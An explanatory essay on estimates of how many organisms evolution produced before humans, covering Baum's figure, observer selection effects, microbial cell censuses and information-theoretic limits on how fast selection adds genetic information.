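# How much searching natural selection did before humans appeared, and how observer selection hides the true amount

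## Natural selection as a search, and where the figure of 10^30 to 10^40 organisms comes from

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. It has operated on Earth for about 3.5 billion years. Computer scientists and philosophers sometimes describe that history as a search through possible organisms, which reached human-level intelligence after a very long run of trials.

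By a rough estimate, natural selection searched through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms before humans appeared. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give this figure in a footnote to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* and credit it to Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist. It covers only one planet, Earth, where intelligent life did arise.

People want the number to judge how hard intelligence is to find. If a blind process found it after a moderate amount of searching, engineers have some reason to hope they can too, though less if the process also needed extraordinary luck.

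### Variation, inheritance and selection

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a sequence written in four chemical letters. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. The number of possible sequences of that length is 4 to the power of 3 billion, or a 1 followed by roughly 1.8 billion zeros. Almost none of them would produce a living organism. Searching here means moving through these possible genomes and occasionally reaching one that builds an organism better able to survive and reproduce.

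This search needs no planner. Offspring differ a little from their parents because DNA copying makes errors and sex shuffles the parents' genes. They still resemble their parents closely, so whatever worked in one generation mostly carries over to the next. Some offspring leave more descendants than others, partly because of their genes. Each birth is therefore a trial of a genome very close to one that has already worked. The environment tests that genome, and the result is the number of copies in the next generation. Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, describe evolution as large populations and many generations that let random mutation explore nearby improvements.

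*Evolutionary Computing* gives a toy example, a program that draws branching figures called biomorphs from nine genes, each with a whole-number value from -9 to +9. One gene sets the width, another the height, another the number of branchings. Nineteen values for each of nine genes make 19^9 possible figures, about 320 billion, which is too many for anyone to look through. But each figure has at most 18 neighbours that differ from it by one unit in one gene, and the two most distant figures are only 162 such changes apart. A breeder who inspects every neighbour, keeps the one closest to the figure she wants and repeats the process could reach that figure from any starting point after looking at fewer than 3,000 figures.

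Computer scientists call this strategy hill climbing. Barto, in *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space*, describes a climber whose every step leads uphill. Natural populations fit this picture loosely, because they consist of many climbers at once and the ground shifts under them as other species change. American Scientist's *Humbled by Evolution* notes that evolution sometimes leaves organisms with parts that work only just well enough, shaped by legacies from their past. One reason is that populations can't easily go back down and start again.

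The search metaphor can mislead, because natural selection has no goal, unlike the biomorph breeder. Baum's book *What Is Thought?* (2004) often says that DNA "discovered" things and evolution "learned". Laakso's review, also titled *What Is Thought?*, treats these phrases as a manner of speaking, which is the only safe way to read them. Intelligence in particular was never a target of selection. Shulman and Bostrom point out that bigger brains use energy and delay maturity, so selection often works against them even where cleverness is useful. It is also not obvious that evolutionary success has a single scale. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, an essay on Baum's book, asks whether humans or ants are the fitter organism, given that ants number around 10^16. "The search that ended in humans" therefore describes the process looking back from our end of it, much as a family tree drawn from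 one person makes all the ancestors look as if they had been aiming to produce that person.

Even with these cautions, we can still talk about search effort, meaning the amount of trying that natural selection did. We can count it in organisms, generations or computation, and the figure of 10^30 to 10^40 is a count of organisms.

### What a power of ten means here

The number 10^30 is a 1 followed by thirty zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude. The range from 10^30 to 10^40 spans ten orders of magnitude, so the upper figure is ten billion times the lower one.

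Shulman and Bostrom cite present-day population estimates of fewer than 10^10 humans, about 10^19 insects, and 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes, the single-celled organisms without a nucleus that include the bacteria. That makes at least a billion insects for every human and several hundred billion prokaryotes for every insect, so adding the insects to the prokaryotes barely changes the total. Only the exponents matter at this scale, so the difference between 4 and 6 × 10^30 does not affect anything that follows, and a method that is wrong by a factor of three is accurate enough.

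### From Baum's 10^35 to the range

Baum's estimate appears in the fifth chapter of his book, which the table of contents on Tufts University's *COMP 150 ECP* course page lists as "Optimization". In the passage Palermo quotes from pages 107–108, Baum very roughly estimates that 10^35 different creatures took part in "the exploration that led to human beings". The quotation doesn't show how he reached this number, and gives no population sizes, generation times or list of which creatures count. Baum uses the estimate to argue that evolution could not have found our DNA by trying genomes blindly, and then to suggest that a far more efficient search, needing about 10^32 trials, might have found it. The argument against blind search would hold even if the estimate were wrong by many orders of magnitude, but there would be too few creatures for the more efficient search if the estimate were more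 than about three orders of magnitude too high.

Eight years later, Shulman and Bostrom reported the estimate as between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures. They too call it very rough, and they add that Baum does not consider the implications of evolution occurring on many planets. The value Palermo quotes, 10^35, is the midpoint of this range on a logarithmic scale, so the range amounts to Baum's number with five orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side.

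In Palermo's quotation, the figure counts creatures in the exploration that led to humans, while in Shulman and Bostrom's footnote it counts creatures that "have existed on Earth". These totals could be very different. If 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes are alive today, as estimated above, then the low end of the range, 10^30, is far too small to count everything that has ever lived, since bacteria have been dividing for billions of years. The low end makes sense only for a narrower class, perhaps one that leaves out most microbes, as the word "creature" does in ordinary speech.

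The figure has some value, but it is one author's order-of-magnitude guess, which others have repeated in slightly different words. Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, admires the book but calls the corresponding estimate of nature's computing effort "very crude". He takes from it the point that most people who compare brains with computers ask what it takes to simulate a brain, but never what it takes to evolve one.

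### Three quantities behind one number

Much of the confusion around the figure comes from using it for three different things.

Earth's count is the number of organisms that have lived on Earth, regardless of how many contributed to human evolution. It is a fact about the past, and is hard to measure only because life has existed for so long and bacteria are so small.

The relevant part is the number of those organisms whose lives contributed to the evolution of intelligence. Once "relevant" is defined, this number is also a fact about the past, but several definitions are defensible. One counts only organisms with nervous systems, on the assumption that the difficult part of intelligence lies in how those systems are built. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so this excludes all earlier organisms, as well as every bacterium since. Going by today's populations, it replaces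 about 10^30 prokaryotes with 10^19 insects, a reduction of eleven orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom attribute this reasoning to the computer scientist Shane Legg. They also note that Baum would resist it, since he thinks some of the important work came earlier, when the genome became organised in a way that made later changes to it more likely to be useful. On that view, many microbes belong in the count.

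The search can also be divided by the problems it solved. Much of it went into the chemistry by which cells handle energy, and much still goes into the contest between immune systems and parasites. A biologist who wants to know what it took to get from the first cells to humans has to count the work on cell chemistry, but an engineer with an electricity supply can leave it out.

A third restriction, to human ancestry, reduces the count greatly. A useful mutation in a beetle does not pass to the ancestors of humans, so a strict reading of "the exploration that led to human beings" excludes all beetles. It covers only the populations from which we descend, including the many members that left no descendants, because failed trials are part of any search. This reading suits a history of our own family. A broader count that includes beetles as failed trials is better for estimating how much searching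 it takes before intelligence appears in any lineage.

The required search is the effort after which intelligent life would be more likely than not to appear. Unlike Earth's count and its relevant part, this is no fact about what happened here. It is a fact about the odds, and Earth's history is only one draw from them. Suppose that every planet with life spends about as much effort as Earth did, and let p be the success probability, the chance that such a planet produces human-level intelligence while it stays habitable. If the planets are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success among n of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p this passes one half when n reaches about 0.69/p. So

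required search ≈ Earth's count × 0.69 / p.

If p is one in ten, seven planets are enough, and Baum's 10^35 becomes 7 × 10^35, a correction too small to matter. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a scenario called Hard Intelligence, in which workable designs for intelligence are so rare and so poorly connected by small improvements that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligence. The required search is then about 10^1035 organisms. Earth's count is the same in both cases, and its uncertainty of ten orders of magnitude is trivial compared with the thousand orders of magnitude of uncertainty in p.

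The correction can also lower the estimate of the required search below Earth's count, if nearly every planet with life reaches intelligence and most do so faster than Earth did. Few writers on the subject seem to expect this. In the *Robin Hanson* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, the economist also describes evolution as searching a big space of possibilities, and he holds that Earth has been very lucky compared with billions of other planets.

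### Asking only the winners

Evolution's success on Earth, the only planet anybody has examined, doesn't show that p is more than tiny, and a lottery illustrates why.

Suppose a reporter wants to know how many tickets it takes to win a lottery, but she interviews only winners. In one town, one ticket in ten wins. In another, it is one in ten million, but so many people play that there are always some winners. Everyone in both towns buys exactly one ticket, so every winner tells her that it took one ticket. However many winners she interviews, she can't learn which town she is in, because only the losers would answer differently and she never meets them.

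Earth's count of organisms comes from a planet where natural selection succeeded in producing observers. A planet where it ran through 10^35 organisms and got no further than algae would have no one to count them. This is an observer selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every evolved civilisation will find that it comes from a planet where evolution managed to produce it, however hard that was.

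Despite this bias, the reporter can still learn some things about the town from the winners. The share of them who are left-handed is a fair estimate for the whole town, because handedness doesn't affect the draw. Shulman draws the same contrast between intelligence and sonar, which bats use to find their way in the dark. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet. We do find it, so it probably isn't extremely hard to evolve. We can't make the same inference about intelligence, because we would have found it on our planet however hard it was to evolve.

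The lottery example assumes that the reporter was sure to find a winner in both towns. If the second town had only a few hundred players and usually no winner, reaching a winner by phone would be good evidence that she had called the first town. Philosophers disagree about whether we can treat our own existence as evidence in the same way, and estimates of the required search differ enormously depending on the answer.

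## Counting the organisms that have lived on Earth

The number of organisms that have lived on Earth is easier to estimate than the amount of search required, because it depends on things biologists can measure, such as how many microbes live in a litre of seawater and how fast they divide. Nearly every organism that has ever lived was a single cell, so the number of organisms is very close to the number of cells. One estimate based on cell division and another based on the carbon that living things have taken up both give 10^39 to 10^40 cells since life began. This is at the top of the usual range of 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. The bottom of that range is close to the number of animals with nervous systems that have ever lived.

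A count up to today also serves as a count up to the arrival of humans, because our species has existed for about 300,000 years, less than a ten-thousandth of the history of life.

### From cells alive to cells born

The great majority of organisms that have ever lived are dead, so a census of living organisms leaves them out. To include them, we need to know how many organisms were born each year and for how many years.

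In *Prokaryotes*, Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe (1998) estimated the number of prokaryotes alive and the number born each year. They calculated the number alive by multiplying the typical density of cells in each habitat by the habitat's volume. For example, the top 200 metres of the open ocean hold about 500,000 cells per millilitre in 7.2 × 10^22 millilitres of water, or 3.6 × 10^28 cells. They did the same for deeper water, soil and the subsurface (land below 8 metres and seabed below 10 centimetres). The total is 4 to 6 × 10^30 cells, the figure that Shulman and Bostrom cite.

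The number of organisms born depends on the turnover time, which is how long a population takes to replace itself. Whitman and colleagues estimated this time mainly from the food supply. Marine algae and bacteria fix about 51 billion tonnes of carbon a year, after subtracting what they burn themselves, and organisms in the top 200 metres consume about 85 per cent of it. Microbes turn perhaps a fifth of the carbon they take up into new cells. Even if they ate all the available food, they could replace themselves only 15 to 60 times a year, or once every 6 to 25 days, depending on how much carbon one cell contains. This agrees with published growth rates, and Whitman and colleagues used 16 days. For photosynthetic bacteria, they used the measured generation time of *Prochlorococcus*, which is very common.

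| Habitat | Cells alive | Turnover time | New cells per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean above 200 m, cells that feed on organic matter | 3.6 × 10^28 | 16 days | 8.2 × 10^29 |
| Ocean, photosynthetic cells | 2.9 × 10^27 | 1.5 days | 7.1 × 10^29 |
| Ocean below 200 m | 8.2 × 10^28 | 300 days | 1.1 × 10^29 |
| Soil | 2.6 × 10^29 | 900 days | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| Subsurface | 4.9 × 10^30 | about 1,500 years | 3 × 10^27 |
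| Guts of domestic mammals | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1 day | 2 × 10^27 |

The last column adds up to about 1.7 × 10^30 new cells a year. Over 3.5 billion years that makes 6 × 10^39. (One could count each division as producing one new organism or two, but a factor of two doesn't matter here.)

The largest populations produce almost none of the new cells. More than nine-tenths of the living cells in the table are in the subsurface, but they produce less than 0.2 per cent of new cells, about as many as the gut microbes of farm animals produce. The ocean's photosynthetic bacteria produce two-fifths of new cells, though they make up fewer than one in a thousand living cells.

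Later researchers have revised the census sharply downwards. Flemming and Wuertz, in *Bacteria and archaea on Earth and their abundance in biofilms*, put the number of prokaryotes in the five largest habitats at 1.2 × 10^30, roughly a quarter of the older total. Most of the difference is under the seabed, where they estimate 4 × 10^29 cells, compared with Whitman and colleagues' 3.55 × 10^30. The older figure relied heavily on samples from parts of the Pacific, and microbes are much scarcer in sediments far from land. Even removing every subsurface cell from the table, however, would lower yearly production by less than one part in 500.

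The ocean figures, which do matter, have held up better. *The biomass distribution on Earth*, by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, combines three more recent sets of measurements, which gave between 8 × 10^28 and 1.7 × 10^29 marine prokaryotes. Its best estimate is 1.2 × 10^29, the same as Whitman and colleagues' figure. Experts still disagree about the deep microbes. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* gives two estimates of the total mass of prokaryotes that differ by a factor of about three, and notes that a large population of slow-growing cells need not produce new ones quickly.

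The subsurface cells may be dividing much faster than the table assumes. Whitman and colleagues questioned the turnover time of 1,000 to 2,000 years because cells that inactive should be mostly dead, yet deep samples contain living ones. They suggested that the cells might contain only a twentieth to a tenth of the carbon assumed, or use their food up to four times more efficiently. If both corrections applied in full, the subsurface would produce 80 times as many cells as in the table, but the world total would rise by only about 14 per cent.

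### Allowing for a less productive past

The weakest step is multiplying today's production by 3.5 billion years, because early life had much less energy to live on. *Productivity of the biosphere before it was powered by the sun*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, puts productivity before photosynthesis at least 1,000 to 1,000,000 times lower than today's. Even long after photosynthesis began, productivity was probably less than a tenth of the modern rate during some periods between 1.8 and 0.8 billion years ago.

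These corrections can't reduce the total very far. If no cells had been born until 600 million years ago, and production had matched today's ever since, the count would still be 10^39, a sixth of the original estimate. To go much lower, we'd have to assume the oceans were also far less productive during the age of animals.

In *How much life has ever existed on Earth?*, the earth scientist Peter Crockford describes a more careful way of estimating past life, which he and his colleagues published in 2023. They started from primary production, the process by which plants, algae and some microbes turn carbon dioxide and similar compounds into living matter. They then converted the amount of carbon into a number of cells.

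Evidence about ancient production comes partly from sulfate in old salt deposits. Reactions high in the atmosphere give oxygen gas an unusual mix of isotopes, and photosynthesis dilutes that mix by releasing ordinary oxygen. Sulfate that formed at the time took in some of the gas, so its isotopes reflect how much photosynthesis was going on. To calculate a rate from them, geochemists also have to estimate how much oxygen and carbon dioxide the air contained. Those amounts are uncertain too, especially for the early Proterozoic, which began 2.5 billion years ago and is when oxygen first built up.

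Crockford and his colleagues estimate that life has produced a total of 10^11 to 10^12 gigatonnes of carbon since it began (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes). The lower figure is about 100 times all the carbon in the Earth. Production can exceed the Earth's carbon because life reuses the same atoms, as Kipp (2023) also notes in *Carbon cycling*, a commentary on the study. The lower figure corresponds to average production of about a seventh of today's 200 gigatonnes a year. The upper figure would require an average above today's, so it's best treated as a generous limit.

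They converted carbon to cells by comparing modern production with the number of cells in the environment today. Crockford likens this to estimating how many people exist from how much food they eat. They estimated that 10^39 to 10^40 cells have lived over Earth's history, or about 10^19 cells per tonne of carbon.

We can check that ratio in two ways. First, dividing Whitman and colleagues' 1.7 × 10^30 new cells a year by 200 billion tonnes of carbon gives 8.5 × 10^18 cells per tonne, which is almost the same. Second, the ratio is physically reasonable, because it means producers fix more than enough carbon to build the cells. At 10^19 cells per tonne, they fix about 100 femtograms (10^-13 grams) of carbon for every new cell, and the average marine microbe contains 11 femtograms, according to Bar-On and colleagues. About a tenth of the fixed carbon would then end up in new microbes, and respiration,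 wood, leaves and larger organisms could account for the rest.

Today's ratio of new microbes to carbon fixed may not, however, apply to a world without forests. In Whitman and colleagues' figures, a tonne of carbon fixed in the ocean corresponds to roughly 15 times as many new microbes as a tonne fixed on land, where much of it becomes wood and leaves. Using the modern global average for the time before land plants would therefore underestimate the number of cells, but by less than a factor of two.

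The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat less reassuring than it first appears. Whitman and colleagues inferred how fast most microbes divide from the carbon available to them, and Crockford's team also used modern conditions to convert carbon into cells. If biologists are wrong about how much carbon it takes to make a microbe today, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction. The second estimate does replace the assumption that nothing changed with a history of productivity. McMahon and Parnell argue in *The Deep History of Earth's Biomass* that before about 400 million years ago, a small, fast-growing population at the surface fed a large, slow-growing one underground. If so, surface microbes have supplied most of the births throughout, and the total doesn't depend much on the underground population, past or present.

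An answer of 10^39 to 10^40 therefore seems safe to within about an order of magnitude.

### Animals with nervous systems

The count is far smaller if we include only animals with nervous systems. No one has published a running total for them comparable to the estimates for cells, but we can get a rough one by the same method, multiplying the number alive by the number of times a year the population replaces itself and by the number of years. If an insect population of 10^19 has replaced itself five times a year for 400 million years, about 2 × 10^28 insects have lived, which is 50 times too few to reach 10^30.

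Nematodes account for the difference. These are roundworms, mostly too small to see easily, and the best-studied species have a few hundred nerve cells each. Soil ecologists estimate that about 4 × 10^20 of them live in the world's topsoil, and 10^21 is a reasonable round number if we add deeper soil and the seabed. If that population was replaced five times a year for 500 million years, the total comes to 2.5 × 10^30 nematodes.

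All of these inputs are uncertain. Many nematodes breed faster than this in a warm laboratory and much more slowly in cold mud. Their fossil record is too poor to show how common they were 300 million years ago. With 4 × 10^20 worms and one replacement a year, the total falls to 2 × 10^29. With 10^21 worms and fifty replacements a year, it rises to 2.5 × 10^31. So 10^30 is close to the middle of the plausible values on a logarithmic scale.

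The total also depends on whether offspring that die young are counted. A fish may lay a million eggs, of which two on average grow up to replace their parents. Censuses leave out most of the others, but natural selection acts on them too, because an embryo that fails to develop is a failed trial. Counting every fertilised egg could raise the total for animals by an order of magnitude or more.

The two ends of the range therefore match the numbers of two classes of organism that have lived, about 10^30 animals with nervous systems and up to 10^40 cells. This match may be a coincidence. On this reading, the range spans ten orders of magnitude mostly because the two classes differ so much in size, and we know the size of each far more accurately than that. Baum's own figure of 10^35 matches neither class, since it is tens of thousands of times larger than the number of animals and smaller than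 the number of cells by a similar factor.

### The populations we descend from

The populations we descend from are a much smaller part of the total. Nobody has measured their sizes, but we can still estimate roughly how many organisms they might have included.

About 10^11 people have ever been born. If our earlier mammal ancestors lived in populations of a million and bred once a year for 200 million years, they add 2 × 10^14 individuals. If the animals before them, many of them small and living in the sea, numbered 100 million at any time and bred once a year for 400 million years, they add 4 × 10^16. These earliest animals make up almost all of the total, and humans are a negligible share. If the population sizes are wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the total lies between about 10^15 and 10^19.

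Counting only direct ancestors, meaning individuals with descendants alive today, should give a lower number, because it would exclude most of the young that died early. The number of adults might not be much lower, because in a freely mixing sexual population, any individual whose line survives long enough eventually becomes an ancestor of everybody.

Extending the count back to the first cells makes it almost useless. If our single-celled ancestors were always rare, with 10^15 alive at a time and each dividing once a day, about 10^27 of them lived in 3 billion years. If they were as abundant as the photosynthetic bacteria in today's oceans, the figure is 2 × 10^39, a large share of all the cells that have ever lived. Fossils are unlikely to show which figure is closer.

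The totals for animals and ancestors in the table below come from the rough assumptions above and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

| Organisms | Alive now | Ever lived | What the count is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells (Whitman and colleagues; Crockford) | 1 to 6 × 10^30 | 10^39 to 10^40 | An upper limit on trials of every kind, including the work on cell chemistry |
| Animals with nervous systems, mostly nematodes | about 10^21 | 10^29 to 10^31 | How much trying went into nervous systems, even very simple ones |
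| Insects | 10^19 | about 10^28 | The same, without the nematodes |
| Populations ancestral to humans, last 600 million years | 8 × 10^9 | 10^15 to 10^19 | How many trials took place in our own line since the early animals |
| Populations ancestral to humans, back to the first cells | 8 × 10^9 | 10^27 to 10^39 | Very little, until someone can estimate how common our microbial ancestors were |

### Common mistakes

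The figure 10^30 can be confusing because it is also roughly the number of microbes alive today. Microbes produce that many new cells about every seven months, so using the living population in place of the historical total undercounts by a factor of about a billion.

A count that includes dead organisms can still be wrong if it assumes that all cells divide as fast as many bacteria do in the laboratory, at least once a day. Most of the 5 × 10^30 cells alive today are deep underground and hardly divide at all. A constant population of that size dividing daily for 3.5 billion years would produce 6 × 10^42 cells, a thousand times too many.

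Counting cells instead of organisms has little effect on the total for all life because single-celled microbes dominate it, as Crockford notes. But it makes a count of animals far too high. The 8 billion people alive contain roughly 2 × 10^23 human cells, over a hundred times the number of animals on Earth. Each person also carries about 7 × 10^13 gut bacteria, based on Whitman and colleagues' figures, and those do count as separate organisms.

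Even among microbes, it isn't always clear what counts as one organism. Flemming and Wuertz describe biofilms, the slimy communities that many bacteria form on surfaces, as a level of organisation well above the single cell. Counting each biofilm as one organism would greatly reduce the number alive today, but it would reduce the historical total much less, because most births happen in open water. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that only about 7 per cent of marine prokaryotes are attached to particles.

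Prokaryotes outnumber animals by about a billion to one but have only about 40 times as much DNA. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* puts the DNA in prokaryotes at 1.6 × 10^31 megabases (millions of DNA letters) and the DNA in all living animals at about 4 × 10^29.

The most misleading mistake is to treat everything that happened in the biosphere as if it had been available to our ancestors. Whitman and colleagues calculated how often rare mutations should occur in the upper ocean, assuming 4 × 10^-7 mutations per gene per DNA replication. For any gene that all the non-photosynthetic bacteria there share, a cell with four simultaneous new mutations in that gene should appear about every 25 minutes. In a population of a million mammals with a million births a year and the same mutation rate, the expected wait is 4 × 10^19 years, nearly three billion times the age of the universe.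 Mammals evolved anyway, because selection can preserve one useful mutation until the next occurs.

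## What a count of organisms says about how the search worked

We can use a count of organisms to rule out blind search, as Baum did with his figure of 10^35, but not to work out what evolution did instead.

### Baum's two calculations

Baum treats the genome as a computer program, a string of ones and zeros, or bits. The simplest way to find a program is to try every string in order of length. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so the longest program this blind search can reach is about log2(number of trials) bits long. With 10^35 trials that is 116 bits, and with 10^40 it is 133. Each DNA letter takes two bits, so 116 bits is 58 letters, enough to specify a chain of 19 amino acids, while a typical protein has several hundred.

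Baum puts the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits. The number of strings of that length has 24 million digits.

The passage that Palermo quotes gives 10^33 as the number of programs to search for a 100-bit program, but the correct number is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A figure of 10^33 would be right for 110 bits. The quotation omits some words just before the number, so the error could be Baum's or Palermo's, but it doesn't affect the conclusion.

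The calculation also assumes that only one genome would work. If many different genomes would build an equally good organism, a blind search has to find only one of them. But 10^35 trials would still be too few unless at least one in about 10^35 random genomes worked, which is roughly the chance of guessing 58 letters of DNA correctly.

Baum then imagines a better method that finds the best n-bit program after looking at n^4 possibilities. For 80 million bits, that is 4 × 10^31 possibilities, which he rounds up to 10^32. Evolution had 10^35 creatures, so such a method could have worked.

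The result depends heavily on the fourth power, which is only a supposition. It also depends on the length of the program, for which there are other estimates. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, note that at least 7 per cent of the human genome is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there usually do harm. Counting every bit of that 7 per cent gives 49 megabytes, or 392 million bits, though they consider this measure of information naive.

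| Length of the program | Trials if n^3 | Trials if n^4 | Trials if n^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million bits (Baum) | 5 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^39 |
| 392 million bits (sites under purifying selection) | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^34 | 9 × 10^42 |
| 6 billion bits (the whole genome) | 2 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^39 | 8 × 10^48 |

A total of 10^35 creatures is enough for n^3 trials at all three lengths, for n^4 at two of them and for n^5 at none. Baum's second calculation therefore shows that his count is compatible with one kind of efficient search, but it gives no reason to think evolution needed close to 10^32 trials.

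### Why organisms are not independent trials

Natural selection, unlike a blind search, builds on partial successes, and this makes an enormous difference to how many trials it needs.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, considers an innovation that takes 40 bits of design, such as a fish's organ for detecting electric fields. About one individual in 10^12 would have all 40 bits right by chance. If the organ can instead evolve in ten stages of 4 bits, one individual in 16 has the next stage by chance, and its descendants inherit that stage and can start on the following one. This works only if each stage is useful by itself.

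Baum adds that hill climbing solves a problem of attribution. An organism has thousands of genes, and its success or failure doesn't show which of them were responsible. But when a mutant differs from its relatives in only one or two places, selection tests that difference in a genome that already works.

Sex speeds up the search further. When two useful mutations arise in different individuals, a grandchild can inherit both, whereas without sex one of the two lines would have to produce the other's mutation again. Baum thought that introns (stretches of DNA that interrupt genes) might even have evolved in places where they help this shuffling to swap whole working pieces, although Palermo notes that the idea was somewhat controversial at the time.

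Some genes also switch other genes on and off. Hox genes help determine which body part grows where, and the gene *ey* works roughly as an instruction to build an eye. Once animals had such genes, a single mutation could lengthen a leg or enlarge a brain and still leave the parts connected. Baum thinks most new body plans since the first two-sided animals came from changes in how animals use genes they already had. An organism count gives equal weight to a beetle with a mutation that might rearrange whole organs and a bacterium, three billion years earlier, with a mutation that changed one letter of the gene for one enzyme.

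How far hill climbing gets depends on how strongly genes affect one another. Peck and Waxman illustrate this with the NK model, a standard mathematical model in which the interactions can be set from none to the maximum. A population starts with a random genome and accepts helpful mutations until no single change would help. With 5 million DNA letters and no interactions, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three-quarters of the letters. With maximal interactions, it stops after about 17 changes, with its genome still almost entirely random.

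A genome of that length has only 15 million neighbours that differ by one letter, so a large population of bacteria could test them all very quickly. After that, billions more organisms might achieve nothing. Real genomes lie somewhere between the two extremes, and we can't tell where from a count of organisms.

The same model shows why Peck and Waxman distrust the 49 megabytes. At the stopping point with maximal interactions, every letter is under purifying selection, because changing any of them would do harm. Counting sites would therefore give 10 million bits, even though selection had made only 17 changes.

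### How much selection can add in a generation

Another way to measure the search is by how much information selection can put into a genome each generation. Biologists have tried to work out an upper limit since about 1960, and their answers differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) measured genetic information by how improbable a genome would be if it arose by chance. Suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a new variant of a gene. Without selection, the variant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of eventually spreading to everyone. If selection makes its spread certain, the population has gained 10 bits. This requires individuals without the variant to leave fewer offspring, and a population can sustain only so much of this before it shrinks.

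Kimura's *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960) calculates the rate at which natural selection adds genetic information by dividing the fitness lost to this process by the natural logarithm of 2. He put the loss at 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals could have gained about 10^8 bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. The value of 0.199 rests on his hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates to keep the total loss of fitness low, not on direct measurement.

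Worden first published his own limit in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring, a species can gain at most about log2(N/2) bits of information per generation. The limit is one bit if two of four offspring survive, and three bits if two of sixteen do. He counts information in traits instead of DNA, so a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed gains one bit. The limit covers all traits combined, and as an illustration he allots the nervous system a tenth of a bit per generation. Over an estimated 100 million generations, that allows at most about 10 million bits for the design of any animal's brain.

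MacKay (2002), in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, reached a very different answer for species that have sex. In his model a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. If children differ from their parents only by mutation, the population gains about 1 bit per generation. Once most bits are good, most mutations are harmful, so more mutation makes the children more varied but also less fit on average. When two parents mix their genomes, the children's fitness varies by about the square root of G, and its average doesn't fall. Keeping the fitter half then raises average fitness by about that amount. For a genome of 10^8 bits, that's on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

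Worden objects that fitness doesn't add up like this. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, however good the others are, and a brain needs its cells to connect in the right way. MacKay assumed only that many small changes combine roughly additively near the current genome. This weaker claim is more plausible for traits such as height, but much less plausible for the origin of a new organ.

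*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022) explains much of the disagreement. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of possible outcomes, compared with evolution without selection. They prove that the gain per generation can't exceed the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies in the population. In sexual populations, the limit doubles if selection acts on both parents.

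A population gets close to this limit only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection makes a variant spread quickly, but the speed doesn't affect the final genome, so much of the selection is wasted. Weak selection slightly shifts the odds at many sites at once. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 40 individuals with 1,000 variable sites maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per site, with very little variation in fitness. They say Kimura's and Worden's limits were so much stricter because both used models without chance, in which weak selection has no such advantage.

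As an example, they take an effective population of 10,000. The effective size is that of an idealised population with the same amount of random change, and it is usually far below the number alive. With a fitness variation of 0.03 on their measure, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations would be enough for 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed.

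The table applies all these limits to 400,000 generations. MacKay gets this number by assuming that our ancestors split from the other apes 4 million years ago and that each generation lasts ten years.

| Limit | Main assumptions | Bits per generation | Bits in 400,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | Fitness loss of 0.199 | 0.29 | 1.2 × 10^5 |
| Worden | Four offspring per pair | 1 | 4 × 10^5 |
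| MacKay, mutation only | Additive fitness, half of offspring survive | about 1 | 4 × 10^5 |
| MacKay, with sex | The same, with a genome of 10^8 bits | about 10^4 | the whole genome, in far fewer generations |
| Hledík and colleagues | Effective population 10,000, fitness variation 0.03 | at most 600 | at most 2.4 × 10^8 |

Selection also has to protect what it has gained, because mutation keeps introducing errors. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, tried to derive a ceiling of 25 megabytes on the useful information in the human genome. A simple simulation of a sexual population failed to reproduce the result. When Wei Dai rewrote the program, the amount of information selection could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* accepts that the calculation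 failed, but points out that the genome may still contain no more than 25 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues give a formula with the same inverse-square relationship for large populations under weak selection, so the simulation was probably right.

### Large populations and long runs of generations

In most rows of the table, the number of organisms makes no difference. MacKay assumed a population of 10^9, which would mean 4 × 10^14 organisms over 400,000 generations. Worden, discussing early *Homo sapiens*, uses a breeding population of about 10,000, which would mean 4 × 10^9. Kimura's, Worden's and MacKay's limits are the same in both cases. According to MacKay, a population twice as large mostly corrects the same defects twice as often. By his reckoning, individuals received about 8 × 10^14 bits from selection over that period, nearly all of them repeats.

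Population size does matter for other things. Suppose two populations each produce 10^15 organisms in total, one with 10^12 members for 1,000 generations and the other with a million members for a billion generations. A mutation that gives its carriers 2 per cent more offspring occurs once in 10^12 births. It should appear about 1,000 times in each population, because the supply of mutations depends only on the number of births.

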